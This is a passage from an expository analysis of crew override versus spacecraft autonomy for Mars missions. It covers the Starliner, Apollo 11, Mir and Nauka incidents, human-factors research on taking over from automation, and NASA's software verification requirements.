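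A crew that accepts nearly all of the software's recommendations may still be checking them. Suppose 95 out of 100 recommendations are right. A careful crew rejects three of the five bad ones and, by mistake, two of the good ones. It still accepts 95, while a crew that never checks accepts all 100. The two crews look almost the same until the software makes a serious mistake, so trainers would have to plant wrong advice in simulations to tell them apart.

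In another case from the station trial, the astronaut had an easy way to check the software's advice, unlike in the case of the buffer container. The analyser aborted a run, and the software diagnosed an underfilled sample bag. "I looked at the bag, and sure enough the bag was empty," the astronaut said later. This was a real decision, because the astronaut accepted the advice only after checking it against evidence the software didn't have.

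The objection is therefore right about only some functions. Approval is meaningful when the crew has independent evidence and enough time to use it. When the crew has neither, designers would do better to let the software act and report than to keep a person pressing "accept" for appearances. The people who set the software's limits before launch would then be making the real decision.

### What divides the three views

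Supporters of full autonomy, crew override and shared authority could agree on everything in these trials and still disagree about a Mars ship. Their differences come down to four questions:

1. How have crews and automation performed in real emergencies? The more often astronauts have rescued a mission from its own software, the stronger the case for an override.
2. Can a person take over in time, after months in which the software has needed no help? If not, overrides and vetoes offer less protection than they appear to.
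3. Can engineers show that the software is safe? Full autonomy needs the most convincing proof, but shared authority adds handovers, which engineers also have to test.
4. Who answers for a decision that the software made? An astronaut who had five minutes to veto it, the engineer who chose the five minutes and the manager who approved the rule could each point to the others.

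## What the flight record shows

In several spaceflight emergencies, people have saved a mission that automation could not, almost always with help from software. A person steering by hand has also caused at least one serious accident. All the automation in the cases below was conventional.

### Starliner's approach to the station in 2024

Boeing's Starliner launched on its first crewed flight on 5 June 2024, carrying NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As the capsule neared the International Space Station the next day, it lost the use of five of its 28 small steering thrusters. It was also leaking helium, the gas that pressurises its propellant.

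An independent team investigated the flight, and NASA released the team's 312-page report on 19 February 2026. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the cost and the loss of manoeuvrability, although nobody was hurt.

*Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) describes Starliner's temporary loss of "six-degree-of-freedom control", the ability to move along three axes and turn about all three. The spacecraft could still make some of these movements. According to the investigators' findings in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), it could no longer move forward, towards the station, and it had only weakened control of pitch (nose up and down) and yaw (nose side to side).

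SpaceNews reported in 2024 that the capsule's own computer had shut the thrusters down. Fault-detection software does this when a thruster appears to be failing, and each shutdown may have been reasonable by itself. But the five together left the ship unable to move forward, although 23 thrusters were still available. A VSM with something like the Fault Impacts Reasoner could have worked out the effect of the fifth shutdown, but it would still have needed a rule for when to keep using a faulty thruster rather than have none.

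People and software then took turns:

| Action | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down five thrusters | Fault-detection software | No forward motion, weaker pitch and yaw |
| Flew the capsule at the 200-metre hold point | Crew, by hand | Time to troubleshoot |
| Test-fired the thrusters | Mission teams | Four of the five came back |
| Flew the final approach and docked | Automation | Docking at 1:34 p.m. Eastern time on 6 June |

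### What manual flying achieved

Wilmore flew by hand for about an hour. Payload and Spaceflight Now (2026) report that the thruster failures forced him to, but Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes the hour as one of the flight's handling tests. Both accounts could be right if a planned demonstration became an emergency.

Wilmore's manual flying kept Starliner under control near the station while the mission teams worked on the thrusters. The investigators concluded that the capsule could not dock until some of the thrusters came back. A hand controller relies on the same thrusters as the autopilot, so Wilmore could not have moved the capsule forward, however skilled he was.

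It is harder to know whether the automation could have held the capsule steady without Wilmore. On Starliner's second uncrewed test flight, in May 2022, three thrusters at the back of the service module failed and the capsule still reached the station, which suggests its software could cope with some losses. Nobody has tried the automation with five thrusters out and the capsule unable to thrust forward, so Wilmore's flying may have been essential or merely helpful.

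At a press conference in July 2024, Wilmore said he had been tempted to give Starliner's handling the best possible score on the Cooper-Harper scale, but also that anyone could tell the thrust and control were "degraded". Boeing's account includes his praise for the handling but not his remark about the degraded thrust and control.

Payload also raised the possibility that extra manoeuvres on this flight had overheated the propulsion system. The investigators concluded, in findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026), that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns. They thought the most likely causes were oxidiser turning partly to vapour before it reached the thrusters, and Teflon parts in the valves squeezing out of shape and restricting the flow. They also listed the physical demands of the guidance system's firing requests, so the automation may have helped to wear out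 the thrusters that it later shut down.

### What restarting the thrusters achieved

Restarting the thrusters made the docking possible. NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* describes a series of hot-fire tests, in which the mission teams fired the thrusters to see whether they worked. With four of the five available again, Starliner had enough fault tolerance (the ability to lose more equipment without losing control) to continue. The automation then flew the last ten metres. Boeing's tolerances for contact were five degrees in orientation and about four inches (10 centimetres) in position. Wilmore said the capsule came "right down the middle".

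Software could in principle have tried the restart itself. The Gateway prototype did something similar when it tried to clear a new fault before replanning. But the people involved also had to decide whether to trust thrusters that had just failed, and whether to continue towards a station with other people aboard.

That decision is the best evidence in this case for human judgement. Isaacman writes that the controllers and crew "appropriately challenged" the flight rules, which engineers write in advance for situations like this, but he does not name the rules. The investigators thought that backing away, the obvious cautious response, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts at greater risk, whether the spacecraft then tried again or returned to Earth at once. A program that strictly followed a rule to back away might therefore have chosen the more dangerous option.

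If the thrusters had not come back, Starliner could not have docked, and the astronauts would have had to return to Earth in a capsule with an unreliable propulsion system. They might have survived, but Scientific American reports that, according to Isaacman and other sources, the loss of control could easily have ended in disaster.

Nobody knew exactly what was wrong with the thrusters when they were restarted. More than a month later, engineers in New Mexico still had not reproduced the temperatures the thrusters had reached in flight. They had begun to suspect that the "doghouses", the structures that hold the thrusters, trapped more heat than expected. In June 2026, NASA's safety panel still listed overheating in the doghouses among the obstacles to another flight.

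A VSM's diagnostic model would probably have contained the same mistaken assumptions about heat, so it could have identified the failed thrusters without finding the cause. The investigators also recommended recording the spacecraft's data at a higher rate to make anomalies easier to detect, which would help software as much as people. But the rescue did not require an exact diagnosis, because trying the thrusters again was enough.

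The organisations that improvised well during the emergency had missed earlier chances to prevent it. Ten thrusters failed in 2019 and three in 2022, and Isaacman writes that the investigations often stopped at the immediate cause, which they sometimes got wrong. The design also lacked the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in development, but engineers identified it only shortly before the crewed flight.

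### Starliner's return without its crew

NASA decided that Wilmore and Williams should wait for a SpaceX capsule, and Starliner undocked by itself on 6 September 2024. Its flight computers guided it towards its braking point. Four large engines then fired for 59 seconds, as Spaceflight Now's *Starliner lands safely in New Mexico* reports. The capsule made what Steve Stich, NASA's commercial crew manager, called a "bullseye landing".

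People still helped with the flight. NASA had simplified the departure to get the capsule away from the station quickly. Mission managers also gave permission for the braking burn (NASA, 2024). The flight shows that the automation could bring Starliner home without a pilot, but not that it could do so without mission control.

The landing also had less safety margin than it appeared to. Two of the service module's thrusters ran hotter than expected, and a thruster on the crew module, the part that carries the astronauts, failed to fire during the descent. If anyone had been aboard, one more failure affecting the same direction of control would "have resulted in a loss of crew", according to the investigators. They suspected that leftover propellant had reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid that corroded the thruster. By September 2026 NASA had concluded that corrosion was the cause,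 according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*.

Neither a pilot nor a VSM could have repaired that thruster during re-entry. Either would have had to rely on the one thruster left for that direction of control.

The safe landing does not prove that NASA was wrong to keep the astronauts off. If the chance of disaster had been one in 20, Starliner would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Stich similarly told reporters that NASA had based its decision on what it then knew about the thrusters (Fortune, 2024).

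Boeing has since changed the helium seals and is redesigning the valves. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reports that NASA was aiming for another uncrewed test in December 2026 or January 2027 and a crewed flight in mid-2028.

### The wrong clock in 2019

Starliner's first test flight, which carried no crew in December 2019, is a better example of automation going wrong by itself. The capsule had taken the wrong time from its rocket before launch, so its clock was about 11 hours out. After separation, the software could not correctly time the engine firing needed to put the capsule into its proper orbit. Instead, it fired the small thrusters far too much and used so much propellant that Starliner could not reach the station.

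Controllers tried to step in but had trouble getting commands through. By the time they had the capsule under control, it was too late to dock. The capsule landed safely two days later.

Extra computers would not have helped if they had all used the same wrong time, which is the kind of common-mode failure that NASA's override rule guards against. An astronaut would at least have had a chance to notice that the engines had not fired on schedule. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said soon afterwards that a crew could have been on its way to the station. This is plausible because the engines worked, but the astronauts would have had to understand the problem before too much propellant was gone.

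NASA reviewed two coding errors from the flight as well as the communication problem. Engineers on Earth, who had access to the code and time to check it, found the second error while Starliner was still in orbit and sent up a correction before the landing. The error could have caused the service module to fire the wrong thrusters after separating from the crew module, and possibly to hit it. An astronaut aboard would have had little chance of finding the error, because it would have had no visible effect until the two modules separated.

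### What "manual" meant on Apollo 11

The first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969, is probably the most famous case of a pilot taking over from a computer. Two things went wrong during the descent.

During the Apollo 11 landing, the lander's computer became overloaded because a radar it did not need for landing was sending it signals that used up processing time. The computer raised several alarms, restarted, dropped its less important jobs and kept the guidance running. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did not know what the alarm codes meant. Controllers in Houston, who had studied such alarms after a simulation, told them to continue. The automation handled the overload well, and the humans contributed by recognising this and not aborting.

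The second problem was that the spacecraft was heading several kilometres beyond its target, towards a large crater surrounded by boulders, which the computer could not detect. Armstrong saw them through the window, took over at a height of roughly 150 metres, flew past the boulders and landed with less than a minute's fuel left.

Armstrong controlled the engines through the computer. He set the lander's tilt with a hand controller, and the computer fired the thrusters needed to reach and hold that angle. He set the rate of descent with a switch, and the computer adjusted the main engine to match. In NASA's current terms, he bypassed the automatic guidance but still relied on the flight control system. This kind of manual flying would have been impossible if the computer had failed completely.

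If Armstrong had not taken manual control, the lander might have tipped over among the boulders or landed on a flat patch by luck. He could also have aborted the landing. The case shows the value of a person who can see what the software cannot. It is weaker evidence about a modern lander that can detect hazards itself.

### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Progress cargo ship hit and damaged the Russian space station Mir while the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by hand, using a remote control. The Russians were testing whether crews could do this from a greater distance, which might have let them stop buying an expensive automatic docking system.

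Tsibliyev had two hand controllers and a television picture from a camera on the cargo ship. He had no reliable readings of the ship's distance or speed, so he had to judge them from the size of the station on his screen. Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. The ship came in too fast, and he could not brake in time. It hit the Spektr module and punctured its hull.

The other two crew members, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, cleared the cables from Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module before the station lost too much air. Clearing the cables also cut off the electricity from Spektr's solar arrays. With Mir turning slowly and short of power, Foale estimated its rate of spin by holding up his thumb against the stars, and controllers used the estimate to fire the station's engines.

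The automatic system would probably have docked the ship without trouble, as it had on many earlier flights. But in 1994 another Progress failed to dock automatically and bumped into Mir. The cosmonaut Yuri Malenchenko then saved the cargo delivery by docking the ship with the same kind of remote control that caused the 1997 accident.

Tsibliyev did not have enough information to do the job safely. An astronaut who overrode a VSM without knowing how much energy was left would be in a similar position.

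### Nauka's unplanned thruster firing

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, its thrusters began to fire as they would to move it away from the station. Russian officials blamed a brief software failure that had triggered the wrong command.

The station lost control of its orientation and turned about one and a half times. Controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module, and then on a docked Progress ship, to counter Nauka's thrust. This continued until Nauka's thrusters stopped, apparently because they had run out of usable propellant.

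None of the seven people aboard could simply switch Nauka off, and controllers in Moscow could not send it commands until it passed over a Russian ground station. If nobody had countered the rotation, the station would probably have spun faster, putting more strain on its structure and solar arrays.

The crew needed an override here but had no usable one. A VSM with authority over every module might have cut off Nauka's thrusters within seconds, but only if Nauka had accepted its commands. Gateway's engineers faced a similar problem with visiting cargo vehicles.

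### Dockings that went to plan

SpaceX's Crew Dragon has the best record for automation. It carried its first crew in 2020, and by late September 2026 it was finishing its 12th regular mission to the station for NASA. On the first flight, the astronauts tried the manual controls during the approach and then let the capsule dock by itself.

Even automated dockings have needed human help. During the Crew-6 mission in March 2023, a faulty sensor on one of the capsule's docking hooks wrongly showed that the hook was out of position. The capsule waited about 20 metres from the station while engineers on the ground checked the other evidence and wrote a software override. It then docked without the astronauts having to steer, but the automation could not determine by itself that the sensor was wrong.

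Crew Dragon's record suggests that routine docking does not need a pilot, as long as the capsule can wait while engineers investigate a problem.

NASA planned the manual flying on Artemis II in April 2026 to see how Orion responded to a pilot at close range, which engineers need to know before a crew has to dock it by hand. But the plan was for a working spacecraft and a crew that expected to fly. A capsule that handles well in those conditions could behave very differently if five thrusters failed.

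### Why these flights cannot settle the matter

Thirteen NASA crews had flown to the station on Crew Dragon by September 2026, counting the 2020 test flight, and none of them failed to dock. That sounds like strong evidence. But suppose each docking had an independent chance of failure, p. The chance of 13 successes in a row is

(1 − p)¹³

| Chance of failure per docking | Chance of 13 successes |
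|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

The flight record makes a failure rate of one in five unlikely. Engineers can barely use it to distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 1,000. Dragon's cargo and private flights add to the record, but distinguishing those rates by flight history alone would take hundreds of flights, and nobody will fly hundreds of missions to Mars before relying on such a system there.

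People also remember human rescues more readily than faults that software fixed. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur over many missions. Software fixes 990 of them, and hardly anyone notices. People handle the other ten and succeed in eight. A history of memorable incidents would then contain ten failures of automation and eight human rescues, although the software fixed 99% of the faults. Comparing that 99% with the people's 80% would be just as misleading, because the people were left with the hardest cases. For a fair comparison, engineers would need to give both the same faults.

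The flight record also has almost no control cases, because nobody can repeat Starliner's approach without Wilmore or Apollo 11's landing without Armstrong. The 2022 Starliner flight is the closest comparison, but it had fewer failed thrusters and kept enough control to reach the station.

The systems called "automation" also differ greatly. Apollo 11's computer had about four kilobytes of working memory and could not detect a boulder. Starliner's software in 2019 could not handle a wrong clock, while Crew Dragon can dock without anyone touching the controls. We can infer little from one system's failure about how often another would fail, and none of them reasons about the whole spacecraft as a VSM would.

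No flight has tested an AI-based VSM in charge of a spacecraft's systems with a crew aboard. The habitat prototype ran an empty mock-up, and the water-analyser software on the station only made recommendations. Most of the incidents here were also steering problems. The Starliner case is the most relevant to a VSM because it involved detecting faults, deciding which equipment to use and changing the plan. However, Starliner's software was never designed to do all of that.

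The human side of the record is no easier to apply to Mars, because it mostly shows crews and controllers succeeding together with almost no signal delay. Controllers on Earth told Armstrong to ignore the alarms, corrected Starliner's code in 2019 and helped to restart its thrusters in 2024. If Starliner had been approaching a station at Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes each way, Wilmore would have had time for only one exchange with Earth during his hour of manual flying.

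## Whether a crew can take over in time

An override only helps a crew member who notices the problem, understands it and still has the skill to act. Armstrong had been in space for four days when he took over the Apollo 11 landing, and Wilmore for one day when Starliner's thrusters failed. Both had trained recently and were watching the approach closely. An astronaut a year into a Mars mission might be asleep, out of practice, or unaware of what the software had been doing all week.

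*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and cockpits, describes why operators struggle to take over from automation. Designers automate what they can, leave people the rest, and expect them to step in when something breaks. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene.

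### Losing track of the spacecraft

People who control a system by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who suddenly has to take over starts without it. Telling people to keep watching the system doesn't help much, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

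Automation can also mask a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a battery slowly loses capacity, a VSM might cut the power for experiments a little more each week. Every schedule would work and no alarm would sound until there was nothing left to cut. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends as well as control the equipment.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of awareness using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people with poorer awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working through the problem and were only watching. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that they were mainly writing about a loop of information, not a loop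 of control. An astronaut could have a working override switch but lack the information needed to use it.

Later research, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored levels between full automation and none as a way to keep people involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) pooled 18 experiments and found that, in general, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the method used to rank the experiments can support such conclusions. Their doubts arose from looking at complex work, which includes running a spacecraft, so the size of the effect in such work is uncertain.

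### Confusing one mode with another

The same action can have different effects in different modes, and the clearest examples come from aircraft. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as they intended.

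Spacecraft have modes too. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* reports that Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying Orion by hand for 41 minutes and tested two thruster modes. If a pilot were wrong about the current mode, the spacecraft could respond unexpectedly to the hand controller.

A VSM would add more modes, especially if the crew could give it different authority over each function, as Gateway's "autonomy dial" would have allowed. Suppose a cooling pump fails and the VSM recommends starting the backup. If the astronaut on duty thinks the VSM is allowed to start the backup itself, nobody will start it.

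### Relying on advice that is usually right

Onnasch and Wickens observe that people sometimes rely too much on automation because it worked for a long time before its first failure. In the water-analyser trial, astronauts generally trusted the software's recommendations and were likely to follow them.

Good software makes this problem harder to detect. If a VSM gives one recommendation a day and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the crew has about a 40% chance (0.99⁹⁰) of seeing no mistakes in the first 90 days, by which time they may have stopped checking.

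An astronaut also can't check every step of a planner's work in time, because the planner can account for more constraints than a person can, and do it faster. Bainbridge argues that people can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Distrust can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with computer assistance, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

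### Skills that fade

In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a 1972 study for NASA, Sitterley and Berge trained 45 novices to fly a simulated spacecraft into orbit and carry out emergency procedures, then tested them after gaps of one to six months. Flying skills remained acceptable for two months, then errors grew by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, depending on the measure. Performance on emergency procedures was unacceptable after one month and more than ten times worse after four. This faster loss of procedural skill is a problem for a crew taking over from a VSM, because restoring power or air depends more on procedures than on steering.

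Docking skills may need frequent practice. Bruguera, Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effects of isolation, confinement and hypoxia*, analysed more than 1,000 simulated Soyuz dockings by 69 people, some at Antarctic research stations and others in Germany. Monthly refresher training kept their performance satisfactory, but they became unreliable when sessions were three months apart. Isolation and low oxygen made the decline worse.

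Spaceflight can impair a pilot. Moore, Dilda and colleagues (2019), in *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, tested eight astronauts in a driving simulator before and after about six months on the space station. On a winding mountain road, they spent 8.6% of the time in the wrong lane before the flight and 25.6% about a day after landing. They had largely recovered four days after landing. Thirty hours of restricted sleep did not cause a similar decline in a separate group, so tiredness alone probably doesn't explain the astronauts' decline.

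The comparison group makes the result less alarming. These 12 people stayed on Earth and spent about 22% of the time in the wrong lane even before an eight-month break, although they drove faster than the astronauts. The astronauts had lost an advantage, but they were not much worse than other drivers. Still, a pilot landing on Mars might have to take over before there was time to recover. The astronauts also had trouble doing two things at once: they could follow a moving target on a screen as well as before, but their average tracking error nearly doubled when they had to enter codes at the same time.

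Evidence is scarcest for the skills a Mars crew would need to run its ship. Healy and Kole (2019) reported that nobody had systematically collected data on how spaceflight affects people's ability to retain trained skills or apply them to new situations.

### Taking over a simulated Moon landing

In *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013), Hainley, Duda, Oman and Natapoff measured what happens when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Thirteen people each flew 24 approaches in a simulator of Altair, a lunar lander from NASA's former Constellation programme. Every approach began on full autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes. In half of the approaches, the landing site changed at the moment of the switch.

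In the easiest mode described in *Lunar landing* (Hainley, 2011), the pilot controlled only pitch. The second mode added roll and yaw, and the third added descent rate. The experimenters measured workload by the pilots' own ratings and their response time on a second task. To test awareness, they had the pilots call out information such as altitude and remaining fuel.

Workload rose sharply at the switch, and the callouts became less accurate afterwards. Both effects were larger when the pilot had more controls to handle. Steering errors were also larger when the landing site changed (p = 0.0005). Altair's size added to the difficulty by making it slow to respond to the controls. Starship is so large that it could have the same problem.

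These were favourable conditions for a takeover. Every approach included a switch, so the pilots knew to expect one, and the display guided their steering. They also didn't have to work out whether the autopilot had failed. A surprise takeover would probably have been harder, although trained astronauts might have done better than these subjects, who had flight-simulator experience.

The results support partial takeovers. A pilot who only needs to change the landing site could leave the descent rate to the computer and have more attention left for the ground. Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017) later built a combined model of the pilot and lander to study how the pilot's attention, workload and awareness change during a takeover.

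### Thirty seconds above the Moon

Suppose a lander is 300 metres above the Moon and descending at a steady 10 metres per second when its software steers it towards a boulder field. The pilot has 30 seconds before touchdown. If noticing and understanding the problem takes 10 seconds and taking control takes 5, the pilot has 15 seconds left to move the lander.

To move sideways, the pilot tilts the lander by 10 degrees, then tilts it the other way to stop. If the engine keeps supporting the lander's weight, the sideways acceleration (a) is about 0.29 metres per second squared. The distance it can move in t seconds is

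d = at² ÷ 4

| Height when the problem appears | Time to touchdown | Time left after takeover | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 30 s | 15 s | 16 m |
| 200 m | 20 s | 5 s | 2 m |
| 150 m | 15 s | 0 s | 0 m |

Sixteen metres is less than a third of Starship's height and might not be enough to clear the boulders. A pilot who already understood the situation would have 25 seconds and could move about 45 metres, so ten seconds of confusion reduces that distance by nearly two-thirds.

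The calculation assumes the lander tilts instantly, so the pilot would actually have less time than it suggests. But the pilot could gain time by slowing the descent, which would use more fuel, or could abort the landing with a single command if the spacecraft allowed it.

### A slow fault in the air supply

A crew taking over from a VSM would often have much more time. For example, four astronauts in a 100-cubic-metre cabin breathe out a total of about 4 kg of carbon dioxide a day. If the removal system starts to fall 10% short, 0.4 kg builds up each day and raises the pressure of the gas by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

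Moore and colleagues put the station's average at just under 4 mmHg, and cite US guidelines that set no time limit on exposure below 7.6 mmHg. Starting from 4 mmHg, the invented crew's cabin would take about two days to reach 7.6. In that time they could consult Earth many times, even from Mars, unless the Sun was blocking communication.

The harder part is knowing what to do, because the removal system might be wearing out, a fan might be blocked, a sensor might be faulty, or the VSM might have reduced airflow to save power. Vera lists what flight controllers consider: how soon a fault will have an effect, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which other readings would confirm it.

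Astronauts on the space station are poorly placed to take over now. Buckland and colleagues explain that they typically can't see the detailed data that ground controllers monitor, and that controllers sometimes operate equipment to test a theory without the crew knowing. A Mars crew with the same arrangement would lack an understanding of the spacecraft's condition from the start.

NASA's *Risk of Adverse Outcome Due to Inadequate Human Systems Integration Architecture* defines the risk as a crew being unable to respond adequately to unexpected critical malfunctions or carry out critical procedures. The "architecture" is the arrangement of people, equipment, data and displays that keeps a mission running. According to Buckland's team, NASA rated the risk "red", or high, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days.

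The response to a fault can be broken into four steps: detecting it, diagnosing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An override covers only the last step. On ten of Apollo's 11 crewed missions, astronauts relied heavily on mission control during a significant anomaly. New vehicles also have more faults. The space station had three or four urgent faults a year in its early period. If a Mars ship had one year like that, its crew would face about seven urgent faults in three years, compared with five at the station's lifetime average rate.

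This is strong evidence that serious faults will happen and that crews now depend on the ground to handle them. It is weaker evidence of how well a crew could do with better data and tools. NASA has been working on that question, and *Space Human Factors Research* (2025) describes seven projects over seven years on supporting more autonomous crews.

### Is manual control useless?

Some people conclude from this research that manual control isn't worth having. *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing* (Chua, Feigh and Braun, 2010) offers some support for that view. It extrapolated from experimental data and found that pilots matched or beat an automated landing system in only 18% of the relevant cases, while using more fuel.

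That would be a good reason not to have a pilot fly every landing. But a pilot serving as a backup only has to help when the main system has failed, and landing in the second-best place would still save the crew.

Pilots could also take over when they shouldn't. Suppose the automation would crash one landing in 100, and that pilots would save half of those. They would prevent five crashes in every 1,000 landings. But if they also took over in 2% of the landings that were going well, and crashed a quarter of those, they would cause about five, so the override would not reduce the number of crashes. Crews therefore need training in when to leave the automation alone as well as in how to fly.

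Crews have taken over successfully under bad conditions. Moore and colleagues recount how a stuck thruster on Gemini VIII in 1966 spun the capsule at nearly one turn per second. The astronauts were disoriented and could not see properly, but they shut down the faulty control system and stopped the spin with the re-entry control system. Soyuz crews have twice switched off automatic docking because of technical problems and docked with the station by hand.

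Bainbridge, too, would leave the fastest failures to automation and the slow ones to people, but adds that for failures in between, well-practised actions can give people more time. On this view, manual control is a poor defence against a short circuit, a limited one against a bad landing site, and potentially a good one against a slow fault in the air supply.

### Keeping a crew ready

Refresher training has better evidence behind it than any other measure. Sitterley and Berge found that briefings and checklists were generally enough to keep up crews' skill in emergency procedures, but that flying skills also required simulator practice. The Antarctic study supports monthly docking sessions, and Moore's team recommends realistic practice shortly before landing.

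Such practice doesn't require a large simulator. Piechowski (2024) describes software that lets people practise spacecraft docking without an instructor. Unfamiliar faults are harder to train for, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge suggests teaching general ways of solving problems, but there is less direct evidence for this than for monthly docking practice.

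Displays that show the software's reasons can backfire. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on simultaneous desktop tasks. Software estimated their workload and could take over some of the work. The experimenters varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and whether the aviators could choose when to hand over a task.

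The explanations increased workload, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. Having a choice about the handover helped them keep track of what was happening and rely on the automation more appropriately. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight. Many respondents to Anderson's survey wanted full explanations, but a VSM that always gave them might make a crew's job harder. However, the test did not involve real flying, and aviators who hand over a task to reduce their workload are in a different position from a crew recovering from a failure.

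Other kinds of display look more promising. In a NASA lunar-lander simulator, live sensor images of the terrain made pilots significantly better at noticing navigation failures introduced without warning. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that touch signals improved awareness among people supervising self-driving ground and air vehicles, without adding to their workload (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*). Participants rated their own awareness, so it is less certain that the signals would lead to faster or better takeovers.

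Regular hand flying is a sensible idea, but there is less direct evidence for it. Bainbridge suggested that operators take control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The 70 minutes of close-range hand flying on Artemis II aren't evidence for regular practice, because NASA was testing how the capsule handled, not how often pilots need to practice. A crew coasting to Mars for months would have little to steer, so most of their practice would have to be simulated.

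With a VSM, an astronaut could similarly diagnose a simulated fault or write a power schedule before seeing the software's answer. This would exercise the relevant skills and keep the crew familiar with the state of the ship. An hour a week would add up to about 156 hours per astronaut over a three-year mission, but nobody has yet shown whether that would be enough.

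## Whether the software can be shown to be safe

If a crew can't always take over in time, more depends on the software being right. Before a VSM may act with people aboard, engineers have to show that the program meets its requirements, that the requirements suit an occupied spacecraft, and that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Testing and mathematical proof work well for checking a program against its requirements, but much less well for finding a missing requirement. Crews also fly too rarely for anyone to measure the remaining risk directly.

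### NASA's rules for safety-critical software

According to NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, part of the agency's software handbook, the software must meet Class A of NASA's general software requirements, as well as a separate software assurance standard and 14 requirements from the human-rating standard, including the one on crew override.

The human-rating standard also sets numerical safety targets for the whole spacecraft, but the handbook does not list these among the 14 software requirements. In effect, NASA asks for evidence of how engineers designed and tested the software rather than an estimate of how often it will fail.

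NASA's *Safety Critical Software Design Requirements* requires software to start in a known safe state, move safely between known states, and end in a safe one. The software must also respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazard. These rules are harder for a VSM to meet with people aboard, because a safe state then has to include breathable air. An operator must also take at least two independent actions to override the software. This guards against accidental overrides but adds a step for an astronaut who is already short of time.

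For testing, NASA requires 100% coverage by a measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take an invented rule that lets a VSM pause carbon dioxide removal only if energy is short, the payload is already off and the machine has rested since its last pause. Four tests are enough:

| Energy short | Payload off | Machine rested | Pause allowed |
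|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of the last three rows changes one condition from the first row and reverses the result. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. With 20 conditions, it would take more than a million, while MC/DC needs as few as 21. NASA also limits each safety-critical component to a complexity score of 15. The score is roughly the number of independent routes through the component's code. Projects need a waiver to exceed this limit or to fall short of full coverage.

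When some code doesn't run during testing, NASA's handbook gives four possible explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code that serves no purpose, or code meant for another configuration. Engineers can investigate each piece until they know which explanation applies.

But a program can pass every test in the table and still endanger the two exercising astronauts in the earlier example, because none of the conditions includes exercise. Coverage has another limit for a VSM, because much of its behaviour comes from models that the code reads. Engineers could test every line of TEAMS-RT and still give it a model that lacks a component, as the water analyser's model lacked the buffer container.

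### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests the code and the models together. Dabney and colleagues describe a plan for Gateway's VSM that began with simulations on ordinary computers and ended with tests on flight-like hardware. Engineers would run standard scenarios, such as a change of orbit or the arrival of another vehicle, and introduce specified faults. They would then repeat the scenarios with randomly varied inputs, measurements and starting conditions, a technique called Monte Carlo analysis. They would also test the system at the limits of what it should handle.

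The number of fault combinations grows quickly. A model with 5,000 faults, like Orion's, has about 12.5 million pairs of faults. If each simulation took a minute, 1,000 computers could work through every pair in about nine days, but every set of three would take them about 40 years. Each fault can also occur at many moments, and tests with real hardware usually can't run faster than real time.

Engineers have to choose which cases to test. Badger (2026) notes in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* that spacecraft test campaigns typically cover the planned uses and a limited number of unusual cases. For Gateway, NASA was exploring ways to supplement these tests.

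### Contracts between managers

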